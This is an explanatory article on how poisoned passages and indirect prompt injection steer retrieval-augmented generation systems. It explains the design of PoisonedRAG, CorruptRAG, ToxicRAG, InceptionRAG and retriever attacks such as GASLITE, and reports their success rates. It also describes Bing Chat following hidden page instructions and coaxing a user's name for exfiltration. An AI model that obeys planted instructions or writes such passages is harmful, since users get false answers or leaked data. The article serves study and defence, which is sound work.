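# How retrieved documents can steer AI answers: poisoning and prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation

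## How retrieved text reaches a model and who can write it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages for a question and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. On its own, a language model answers from its training data, which stops at some date and rarely includes a company's private files. A RAG system adds a corpus, the set of documents it retrieves from, such as an encyclopedia, a company's manuals, a mailbox or the open web. Customer-service bots and workplace assistants commonly work this way. So does AI search, in which services such as Google's AI Overviews answer from web pages they retrieve.

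Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They showed that replacing the copy with a newer one updated the system's answers. This advantage is also the security problem, because anyone who can change the corpus can change the answers without touching the model or the user's question. A passage that an attacker writes or alters for this purpose is called a poisoned passage.

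### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into chunks, or passages, which it stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks. Commercial chunks are longer. The documentation for OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a developer service that OpenAI scheduled to close in August 2026, gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. The reference page for OpenAI's *Vector Stores* lists the same default. With that much overlap, nearly every sentence in a long document, including a planted one, appears in two chunks.

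Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes how cutting a document into chunks separates each chunk from its context. Anthropic was concerned that the system then fails to find relevant material, but the loss of context also matters for security. A reader's comment beneath an official announcement can become a chunk with nothing in its wording to distinguish it from the announcement.

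Next, an encoder (a smaller model) turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too. The retriever scores each chunk by comparing its list with the question's, often with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. It then keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10, while OpenAI's file search passed up to 20 chunks to its newer models. Many systems also run a keyword search, and many add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retrieved chunks; OpenAI's file search had both.

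The last step is to assemble a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system text), the user's question and the retrieved passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the whole procedure into one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, R(q, D) the top-k passages, P the developer's instructions, F the model and y the answer. An attacker who can write to D can change y without controlling q, P or F.

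In 2020, Lewis and colleagues paired the question with each passage separately and then blended the resulting answers, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that gives the model all k passages together as context for a single answer. A sentence in one passage can therefore affect how the model handles the others.

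### A planted passage takes a place

Suppose a shop runs a RAG assistant with k set to 2, and a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. The scores below are invented, but a real retriever does the same arithmetic.

| Passage | Score | In the prompt before | In the prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text: any laptop can go back within 90 days | 0.88 | not yet written | yes |
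| Shop's policy: laptops can go back within 30 days | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| Shop's exception: 14 days if the box is open | 0.74 | yes | no |
| Shop's delivery charges | 0.41 | no | no |

The outsider's false sentence has also displaced a true one from the prompt, the exception for open boxes. Even if the model gives more weight to the shop's policy and answers "30 days", a customer with an open box still gets the wrong answer. A second planted passage scoring above 0.82 would displace the policy too.

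Adjusting the retrieval settings offers limited help. Raising k to 3 brings the exception back but leaves the planted passage where it was. Setting a minimum score of 0.80 drops the exception and keeps the planted passage. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, not whether it is true or who wrote it, so an outsider who can guess the question can write a passage that scores high. A reranker may change the order, but it also ranks by relevance.

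### False claims and instructions

Once a poisoned passage is in the prompt, it can steer the model by stating something false that the model accepts as evidence or by giving an instruction that the model carries out. Tran and colleagues make the same distinction between "misleading evidence" and an "instruction-bearing payload".

In Zou and colleagues' example of a false claim, a planted passage leads the model to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The model is answering from the passages supplied, as it was meant to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of a planted instruction. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The attack works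 because the model treats part of the document as an order, so it can work even if everything the CV states about the candidate is true.

False claims and hidden instructions in retrieved text need separate defenses. A model that never followed instructions found in a passage would still repeat a false return period, and a corpus whose factual statements had all passed a check could still contain a hidden command. Instructions can also affect more of what the model does. A false claim about laptops affects answers to questions about laptops, whereas an attacker can instruct the model to suppress other sources or to use any tools the application gives it.

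Injected instructions and false claims may also differ in how easily a defender can spot them. Zou and colleagues argue that injected instructions are less stealthy, and cite earlier studies in which detectors caught them with few false alarms. David C is more doubtful, at least about filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command without limit. A false claim in plain prose doesn't have to be reworded, because it looks like other passages in the corpus.

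Researchers have concentrated on planting text in the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 135 studies published up to April 2026, 64 of them mainly about attacks. In 42 of those 64, the attacker first acts by adding content to the corpus, while only one is classified mainly as exploiting text after retrieval. The difference is partly due to the survey classifying each paper by the first point at which the attacker intervenes, so a planted instruction counts as planted content. The counts are therefore better evidence of where attackers first intervene than of whether they use poisoning or prompt injection.

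### One stream of text

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in the early cases users typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker can be someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions placed in material that a model will read, and argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions".

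They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on mock applications they built with prepared content. For Bing Chat, they put instructions in a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display, then opened the page with the chat sidebar switched on. The model followed the instructions. Requests that the chat window would normally have blocked got through when they were placed in the page, and in most cases the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they are little guide to how often it works today, because they didn't measure success rates and the models are now three years old.

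David C explains why prompt injection works by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language model instead receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label parts of the sequence and train the model to respect the labels, but training does not guarantee that it will. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

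In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured this separation using harmless stray requests. In one of their 9,160 test cases, the model has to classify the sentiment of a short business text that ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request when it should only have classified the text. They place each stray request once among the instructions and once in the data. Among the requests the model answers when they are placed in the instructions, the separation score is the share it does not answer when they are placed in the data. A model that answered 100 requests in the instructions and 60 of those same requests in the data would score 0.4. In their prompt for GPT-4, they marked off the data and told the model never to treat it as instructions. Even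 so, no model they tested achieved high separation, and the remedies they tried, rewording the prompt and further training, either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those are 2024 models, and developers have since relied heavily on role tags, markers that label each stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool such as a search engine. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models track those tags internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped real user messages in tool tags. On four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still rated the text 76–88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool", so the wording affected the rating more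 than the tag did. Higher "user" ratings also went with more successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the planted command was rated least like user text, and 70% in the group where it was rated most like user text.

Current models do, however, resist the familiar form of the attack. In the same paper, Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, and it succeeded in at most 2% of runs on every model except OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. They attribute this resistance to the models recognizing known patterns, because the same command succeeded in 56–70% of runs once they added text imitating the model's own reasoning. That seems the most likely explanation, though four mid-sized models are weak evidence for claims about how the largest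 ones represent their input.

Even if the model always followed the tag, this would solve only part of the problem, because the tag marks the channel through which text arrived, and all retrieved passages arrive through the same one. A passage written by the personnel department and one written by a stranger would get the same tag. A developer can add a name or an address beside each passage, which may well help, but the model receives that as more text, and an attacker can write text that looks like it.

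### Who can write, and to what effect

Publishing a web page is the easiest way to get text to a model, because an AI search service may fetch any public page that ranks well for a query. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers can promote a hostile page with ordinary search-engine optimisation. Attackers can also use social media posts and the documentation files of public code projects. Editing a wiki is the next easiest route. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and their own attack needs only a handful of passages per question.

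A private store can still contain untrustworthy text. Colleagues write most of what a workplace assistant retrieves, and one of them may be hostile or may have lost control of an account. Access permissions limit which documents a person's search can return, but they do not check whether the text in those documents is honest. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email, and if the assistant searches that mailbox, the message joins the corpus alongside confidential ones. Customers can also add text by filing support tickets if the company indexes them. These outsiders do not have to break in, because mailboxes and ticket queues are meant to accept their messages.

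Xu and colleagues classify attacks on RAG under the usual three headings of computer security: integrity, availability and confidentiality. The simplest breach of integrity is a changed answer, such as a wrong name or a false report that a company faces bankruptcy. Changing a ranking or summary also breaches integrity, as when a shopping assistant favours one brand or a digest leaves out an inconvenient source. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly and to slant its answers towards a chosen political side. Planted text breaches availability when it causes the system to refuse a question that it would otherwise have answered.

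Confidentiality fails when private data leaks. Security engineers call a deliberate leak exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, planted text led the model to coax a user into giving their name and then offer a link with the name in its address, so that clicking the link would send the name to the attacker. With RAG, the attacker may not need to get the data from the user, since retrieval can put private documents and the attacker's text into the same prompt. A false claim can be enough to change an answer or a ranking, but a leak of this kind generally takes an instruction, because a false claim alone does not direct the model to send data anywhere.

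## PoisonedRAG: planted passages that change a factual answer

Researchers who study false claims in retrieved text often measure their results against an attack called PoisonedRAG, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Zou and colleagues built it to test whether an outsider could change a system's answer to a chosen question by planting a handful of passages among millions of legitimate ones. Several later teams have tried to get the same effect with fewer passages.

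### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker chooses a target question and the false answer that the system should give. The attacker can't read the corpus, see the language model's parameters or send the model test questions, but can add a few passages to the corpus for each target question, five in most of the experiments. Zou and colleagues consider both a black-box attacker, who can't see the retriever's parameters or query it, and a white-box attacker, who has the parameters. Anyone would have them if the developer had picked a publicly available retriever.

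In the notation used earlier (R for retrieval, D for the corpus, F for the model and P for the developer's instructions), the attacker wants to

maximise over Γ: (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = aᵢ ]

Γ is the set of planted passages, and D ∪ Γ is the corpus with them added. The sum runs over the M target questions, each with a false answer aᵢ that the attacker chose. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

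An attacker in this position cannot calculate the best Γ, because that requires access to the corpus and the model's parameters. Even an attacker who had both would find it hard to use the usual method, which improves a solution in small continuous steps, because text changes a word at a time. So Zou and colleagues derived two conditions from the formula and wrote passages to satisfy them.

### Why each passage has two parts

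To meet the retrieval condition, the planted passage must be among the top-k results for the target question, so its embedding must lie close to the question's. To meet the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to give the attacker's answer when it is the only passage provided. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that produces this answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

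The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is the text most similar to it but contains no answer. A persuasive false story containing the answer may not resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to find it. Zou and colleagues therefore write one text for each condition and join the two.

PoisonedRAG uses GPT-4 to write a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. It then gives a model that text and the question, and requests a new version if the model answers anything else. This took between one and three attempts on average. To get the passage retrieved, the black-box attacker puts the target question at the start. In an example about the head of OpenAI, the question is followed by what reads like a short news item, in which Tim Cook of Apple joins OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024. The white-box attacker swaps words in the question to bring the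 passage's embedding closer to the question's, which usually leaves a jumble of words. On Natural Questions, one of the paper's three sets of test questions, this gained nothing with the default model, as both versions succeeded on 97% of questions.

PoisonedRAG also tested each part of the planted passages alone. On Natural Questions, copies of the question took all five places in the prompt but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false stories alone took about half of the places and produced it 69% of the time. On another dataset, HotpotQA, the stories worked just as well without the question in front, because they already took 99% of the places. An attacker therefore needs to add the question only when the false story doesn't already resemble it.

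### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The corpora for the first two contain 2,681,468 and 5,233,329 passages from Wikipedia, and the MS-MARCO corpus contains 8,841,823 passages from web pages. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. For each question, the retriever passed the top five passages to the model. The researchers tested eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Without an attack, the default model, PaLM 2, answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the set.

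With five planted passages per question, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS-MARCO questions. Across all eight models, the black-box attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time. Even a corpus of 2.68 million passages gives little protection, because a planted passage has to outscore only the few genuine passages that rank highest for the question. The attack did about as well against a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages.

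The 97% figure mainly measures how completely the attack took over retrieval. The attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, the planted passages took 96% of the places, so for most questions the model received only the attacker's text. The figure is much weaker evidence of what a model does when sources disagree. A second experiment is more useful for that, because Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five and filled the remaining places with genuine ones.

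| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the model was given one planted passage and four genuine ones, it still gave the false answer about half the time. Part of the reason may be that a genuine passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer, so the planted passage answers the question most directly.

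Retrieving more passages weakens the attack, but only gradually. Once the number of retrieved passages, k, exceeds the number planted, every additional passage is unpoisoned and the success rate falls. At k = 50, the five planted passages make up at most a tenth of those retrieved, yet the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Planting more than five can partly restore the success rate.

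Older attacks that met only one condition rarely changed the answer. Strings of characters tuned for the retriever made up nearly all the retrieved texts but changed only 1% of the answers on Natural Questions. Strings tuned to push the model towards the false answer never reached it, and that attack had a 2% success rate. A planted command to give the false answer, with the target question added, succeeded much more often, on 62% of Natural Questions and 93% of HotpotQA questions.

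Zou and colleagues also attacked two more elaborate designs. Self-RAG trains the model to criticise the passages it retrieves, and CRAG adds a separate evaluator that grades them. The black-box attack succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against both. The researchers attribute this to the planted passages being relevant to the question, which is much of what such checks measure. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time.

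### When a mention counts as a success

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which can overcount successes. GPT-4 once replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one, and the automatic check counted this as a success. The error was small in this experiment. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose by one point for PaLM 2.

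It could be larger with models that discuss conflicting sources at length, since a careful answer might mention the false claim to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, score mentions and endorsements separately. They report that which defence ranks best can depend on the criterion used, so success rates are hard to compare across papers that score answers differently.

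### How realistic the assumptions are

An attacker who plants passages in advance has to guess what someone will ask, but doesn't need to match the wording closely. Zou and colleagues planted passages for a set of target questions, then had GPT-4 rephrase each question five times. The black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. On MS-MARCO, where it fell furthest, it was still 79%. The passages had almost no effect on questions about other subjects. Among 1,000 such questions, 0.3% retrieved a planted passage and none received a changed answer. The attack is therefore hard to notice, because the system behaves normally for nearly everyone, but the attacker needs new passages for each question (passages that many different questions retrieve require another technique). Guessing is easiest for questions that people ask often, such as whether a company is solvent or how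 to reach its support line.

The reliance on short factual questions is a more serious limit. The researchers chose them because they have definite answers to check. They got similar results when the system had to say whether passages supported or refuted a claim, with a 97% success rate in the black-box version. But people also ask RAG systems for advice, comparisons and summaries, where an answer may draw on every passage and the attacker may want to change its emphasis. The success rates for short answers are a poor guide to how much five planted passages would change such an answer.

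Of the attack's assumptions, write access varies most between systems. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia that Zou and colleagues cite comes from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others on poisoning training datasets, which did not test whether an attacker could reach a RAG system through Wikipedia. The PoisonedRAG researchers added their passages directly to stored corpora. A real attacker would have to get an edit past Wikipedia's editors and keep it there until the system copied the page. They would probably also have to disguise the edit, since an encyclopedia article rarely has a paragraph that opens with a user's question. The system might then split the page so that the question and the false story ended up in different chunks, or shared a chunk with unrelated text. The estimate makes access to Wikipedia plausible, but the 97% success rate applies only if the passages get through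 all of these steps intact.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those that give the correct answer, and that planting so many takes more effort and is easier to detect. To estimate how many correct passages there usually are, they took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o mini judge the top five passages for each. Most questions had fewer than three passages that supported the right answer, so five planted passages are more than enough to outnumber them.

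The objection is a fair criticism of the 97% figure, but "only" is too strong. The attack is much more reliable when planted passages outnumber correct ones, but it can also work when they don't. In Zou and colleagues' data, it succeeded about half the time when just one of the five retrieved passages was planted. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues cut PoisonedRAG to a single planted passage, the black-box version still succeeded between 52% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

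### How one passage came to suffice

A PoisonedRAG passage states the false answer without acknowledging that other sources disagree. When the model also receives a passage with the correct answer, neither passage gives a reason to prefer it over the other. Later single-passage attacks include a reason to prefer the false answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose CorruptRAG, an attack in which the planted passage names the correct answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. The model is then likely to treat honest passages that repeat the correct answer as outdated too. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system before the attack. The attack doesn't seem to depend on any single word, since it kept working when the researchers removed "outdated", "latest" and two other key words one at a time.

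A second version has a language model rewrite this template as ordinary prose, with the aim of affecting related questions too. Suppose the false claim is that we live in the 19th century. The template changes the answer to "What century do we live in?", but a user who asks "Are we living in the 19th century?" still gets a correct "no". The rewritten passage states the claim as general knowledge, which the answering model can apply to both questions.

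With one planted passage in the top five, the two versions succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They also remained effective when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30. Additional genuine passages weaken the effect of a planted passage that only asserts the false answer, but they have less effect when the planted passage also gives a reason to disregard them.

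In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AuthChain, an attack that puts a chain of invented evidence and a sign of an authoritative source into one document. They designed it partly for multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks on six models. They acknowledge that they tested only factual questions, mainly on public corpora such as Wikipedia, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a private corpus or one whose owner verifies its content.

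*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the outdated answer with the invented authorities and adds a story to connect them. The planted passage starts with what everyone used to believe, then describes events that supposedly overturned it, and finally lists institutions that have accepted the new answer. In one example, the question is about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise. The passage acknowledges that earlier cast lists named Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. Real corrections often read like this, and a model that can't check the archives has little basis for rejecting the passage.

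Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, planting one passage per question. The ranges run from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Attack, one passage per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
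| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Passages that explain why the other sources are wrong probably do work better than passages that only contradict them, but the exact ranking of the attacks is less certain. Each figure comes from one run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. The corpora were also small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 honest passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned and each question had little honest evidence. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 honest passages, ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack shrank to between 0 and 4 points.

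The MS-MARCO results also show that an attack can be retrieved less often and still change more answers. In the test of ToxicRAG, the later attack, planted text of any kind reached the top five for 66% of the questions and the attack succeeded on 61–63%, so it seems to have worked nearly every time planted text was retrieved. In the PoisonedRAG test, planted text reached the top five for 88% of the questions but changed the answer for less than half.

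Success rates also vary widely between papers. CorruptRAG's template succeeded at least 84% of the time in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests but at most 58% of the time in Lu and colleagues' tests. The models and corpora were different, and Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer adopted the false claim. A success rate is therefore best used to compare attacks within the same experiment, not to estimate the chance that an attack would work against another system.

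### Splitting the falsehood in two

In all of these attacks, at least one planted passage states the false answer to the target question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, remove that statement and leave the model to infer the false answer. In their example, the attacker wants the model to answer "Argentina" when asked who won the 2018 World Cup. One planted passage states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the same team won the 2016 Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage connects Argentina with the World Cup, so a filter that examines passages one at a time may flag neither, but a model that reads both can draw the conclusion.

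PoisonedRAG's generation condition requires each passage to produce the false answer when the model reads it alone. In InceptionRAG neither passage could do this, so the condition applies to the pair. The retrieval condition is stricter because both passages have to reach the model. With the usual retriever, both were still in the top ten for every target question in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and for 95% of those in MS-MARCO.

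With two planted passages among ten, InceptionRAG succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 32.3% for PoisonedRAG. The gap was smaller on HotpotQA, at 90.3% to 76.2%. The comparison favours InceptionRAG because its attacker can send questions to the system and read the replies, while PoisonedRAG's cannot. The attacker uses the replies to choose short tags for the ends of the passages. Some tags claim that the text is verified, and others tell the model to make the logical connection. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 42% without tags and 50% with one pair of tags for every question. It reached 88% after the attacker tried alternatives for individual questions, using up to 25 queries each. On MS-MARCO, the single pair of tags did worse than no tags. Most of InceptionRAG's advantage therefore comes from trial and error against the target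 system, and part of it comes from text that is closer to an instruction than to a false claim.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, about half the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers suggest that small models often fail to connect the two passages. That is plausible, but the models differ in more than size. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave the false answer 82–88% of the time across the three sets, so a model trained to reason does not appear any safer here.

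### Harder question sets and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from the same three question sets, and there is evidence that such sets overstate the attacks' success. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on CorruptRAG, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets, but their success dropped significantly on the expanded ones. They also found that more complex systems remained open to poisoning, including those that retrieve in several steps, hold a conversation, handle images or act as agents.

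Newer models resist these attacks better, but the attacks still often succeed. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-passage attacks on four cheaper models and four frontier models. Averaged over three datasets, all five were less effective on the frontier models. The success rate of PoisonedRAG with one passage fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, and that of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fell from 76.5% to 64.7%. Progress between model versions was uneven. The paper's own attack, also called DenialRAG, succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5.

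Other results from 2026 rest on less evidence. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests a different kind of poisoning on several recent models and reports success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. Each model had only 15 trials, so the first two rates represent seven and nine successes, too few to rank those models. Llama 4's result, 14 out of 15, is harder to attribute to chance.

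*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies AI agents that solve security challenges using a collection of write-ups, in which a single poisoned write-up can change what the agent does. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of the false claims that Claude Opus 4 had accepted, but other claims still misled the newer models. The paper attributes the improvement to better models' ability to refute more claims from their own knowledge or by reasoning. *DenialRAG* likewise suggests that frontier models check a passage against what they learned in training.

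If that is right, the improvement will be greatest on the kind of question these experiments use. A model has probably learned who composed the theme from *Mission: Impossible*, one of Zou and colleagues' target questions, and can keep that answer when a passage contradicts it. But it hasn't learned a particular shop's return period or which supplier a company switched to last month, and developers use RAG largely to supply such facts. A planted passage about a policy change would conflict only with other retrieved passages, so lower attack success rates on public trivia may overstate how well newer models resist false claims about private or recent matters.

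## Documents built to be retrieved widely or to block an answer

A PoisonedRAG passage works for one question and its rewordings, so an attacker who wants to affect many questions has to write many passages. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues built passages that a retriever returns even for questions the attacker has never seen. They attacked only the retriever and didn't measure what a language model would then answer.

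### One passage close to many questions

Each embedding is like an arrow from a common starting point. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A passage therefore scores higher when its arrow is longer or points in nearly the same direction as the question's.

Zhong and colleagues take a sample Q of questions and look for the passage a with the highest average score:

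maximise over a: (1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a)

E(q) and E(a) are the embeddings of a question and of the passage, and the sum runs over the sample. Because E(a) is the same in every term, it can come outside the sum:

(1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a) = [ (1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) ] · E(a)

The expression in brackets is the average of all the questions' arrows. The attacker needs one passage whose arrow is long and points in the same direction as that average.

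Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of the usual several hundred, and questions A and B had the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Passage | Dot product with A | Dot product with B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, about B: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Planted: (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the dot product, the planted passage ranks above the right passage for both questions, although it is about neither. Some retrievers instead use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The planted passage then ranks second for both questions, which still gets it into a prompt with room for two passages.

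The attacker also has to find text with such an embedding. Zhong and colleagues start with a random 50-token passage from the corpus and change one token at a time. At each step they pick a position, use the retriever's gradients (which estimate how a small change would affect the score) to shortlist 100 replacements, and keep the one that raises the score most. This method requires access to the retriever's parameters. After 5,000 steps the text is mostly gibberish, with a few words related to the target questions. A passage aimed at basketball questions included "rookie", "bulls" and "russell".

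If the questions cover many subjects, a single centre may lie far from most of them. Zhong and colleagues therefore sorted the sample with k-means, which groups nearby embeddings, and built one passage for each group. They tested these passages on new questions from Natural Questions, planting them among the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages that PoisonedRAG later used. The table gives the share of those questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

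| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several question sets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

When the attack added 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every retriever in the table retrieved at least one of them for at least half of the questions. Against Contriever, 50 passages built from Natural Questions also worked in corpora on other subjects, where at least one was retrieved for 94% of questions on a set of financial documents and 76% of those on a set of scientific papers.

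These figures overstate the danger to a typical RAG system in two ways. Many systems pass only 5 or 10 passages to the model, so a text ranked eighteenth would not reach it. The passages also contained no message. When the researchers began the passages with a fixed conspiracy theory about chemtrails and optimised only the rest, one passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions, even with Contriever. With ten passages, the figure was 59.6%.

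### Why retrievers differ

Contriever was the default retriever in PoisonedRAG and a common choice elsewhere, so it matters whether other retrievers are as vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. Their attack, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message intact and adds about 100 optimised tokens after it. It changes several tokens per round and discards any change that would be lost when the tokens are converted to text and back. Zhong and colleagues' method lacks this check, so a retriever often splits its text into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. The success rates reported for that method therefore assume more control over the tokens than someone posting text on a website would have.

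Ben-Tov and Sharif varied what the attacker knows about the questions. When the attacker knew the exact question, GASLITE always ranked its passage first on all nine retrievers. For a known subject, such as Harry Potter, they built ten passages from half of the MS-MARCO questions on it and tested them on the other half. In a corpus of 8.8 million passages, the ten reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers, averaged over eight subjects. When the attacker had no particular subject, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions on most retrievers, though Contriever's 84% with a single passage is an exception. An attacker who targets one subject is therefore a much more serious threat than one who tries to appear everywhere.

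The way a retriever measures similarity explains part of the difference. GASLITE did best where it could produce unusually long embeddings, which raise a passage's score only in dot-product retrievers. Zhong and colleagues had already found that capping the length of all embeddings cut their attack's success against Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. The cap would probably do less against an attacker who planned for it. When Ben-Tov and Sharif rejected passages with longer embeddings than any legitimate passage, a version of GASLITE that avoided long embeddings still reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen questions on a subject. One of the four dot-product retrievers gave GASLITE little room to lengthen its embeddings, so using the dot product does not make every retriever an easy target.

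Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, those with embeddings crowded closer together seem easier to attack. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a similarity near zero. The embeddings of a retriever called MiniLM are nearly this evenly spread, and the attacker's message, with nothing added, had an average similarity of 0.016 to unrelated questions. In another retriever, E5, the figure was 0.685. E5's embeddings crowd into a narrow region, so a passage in the middle is already close to many questions, and E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation and leave the cause open, which is right given how few retrievers there were to compare.

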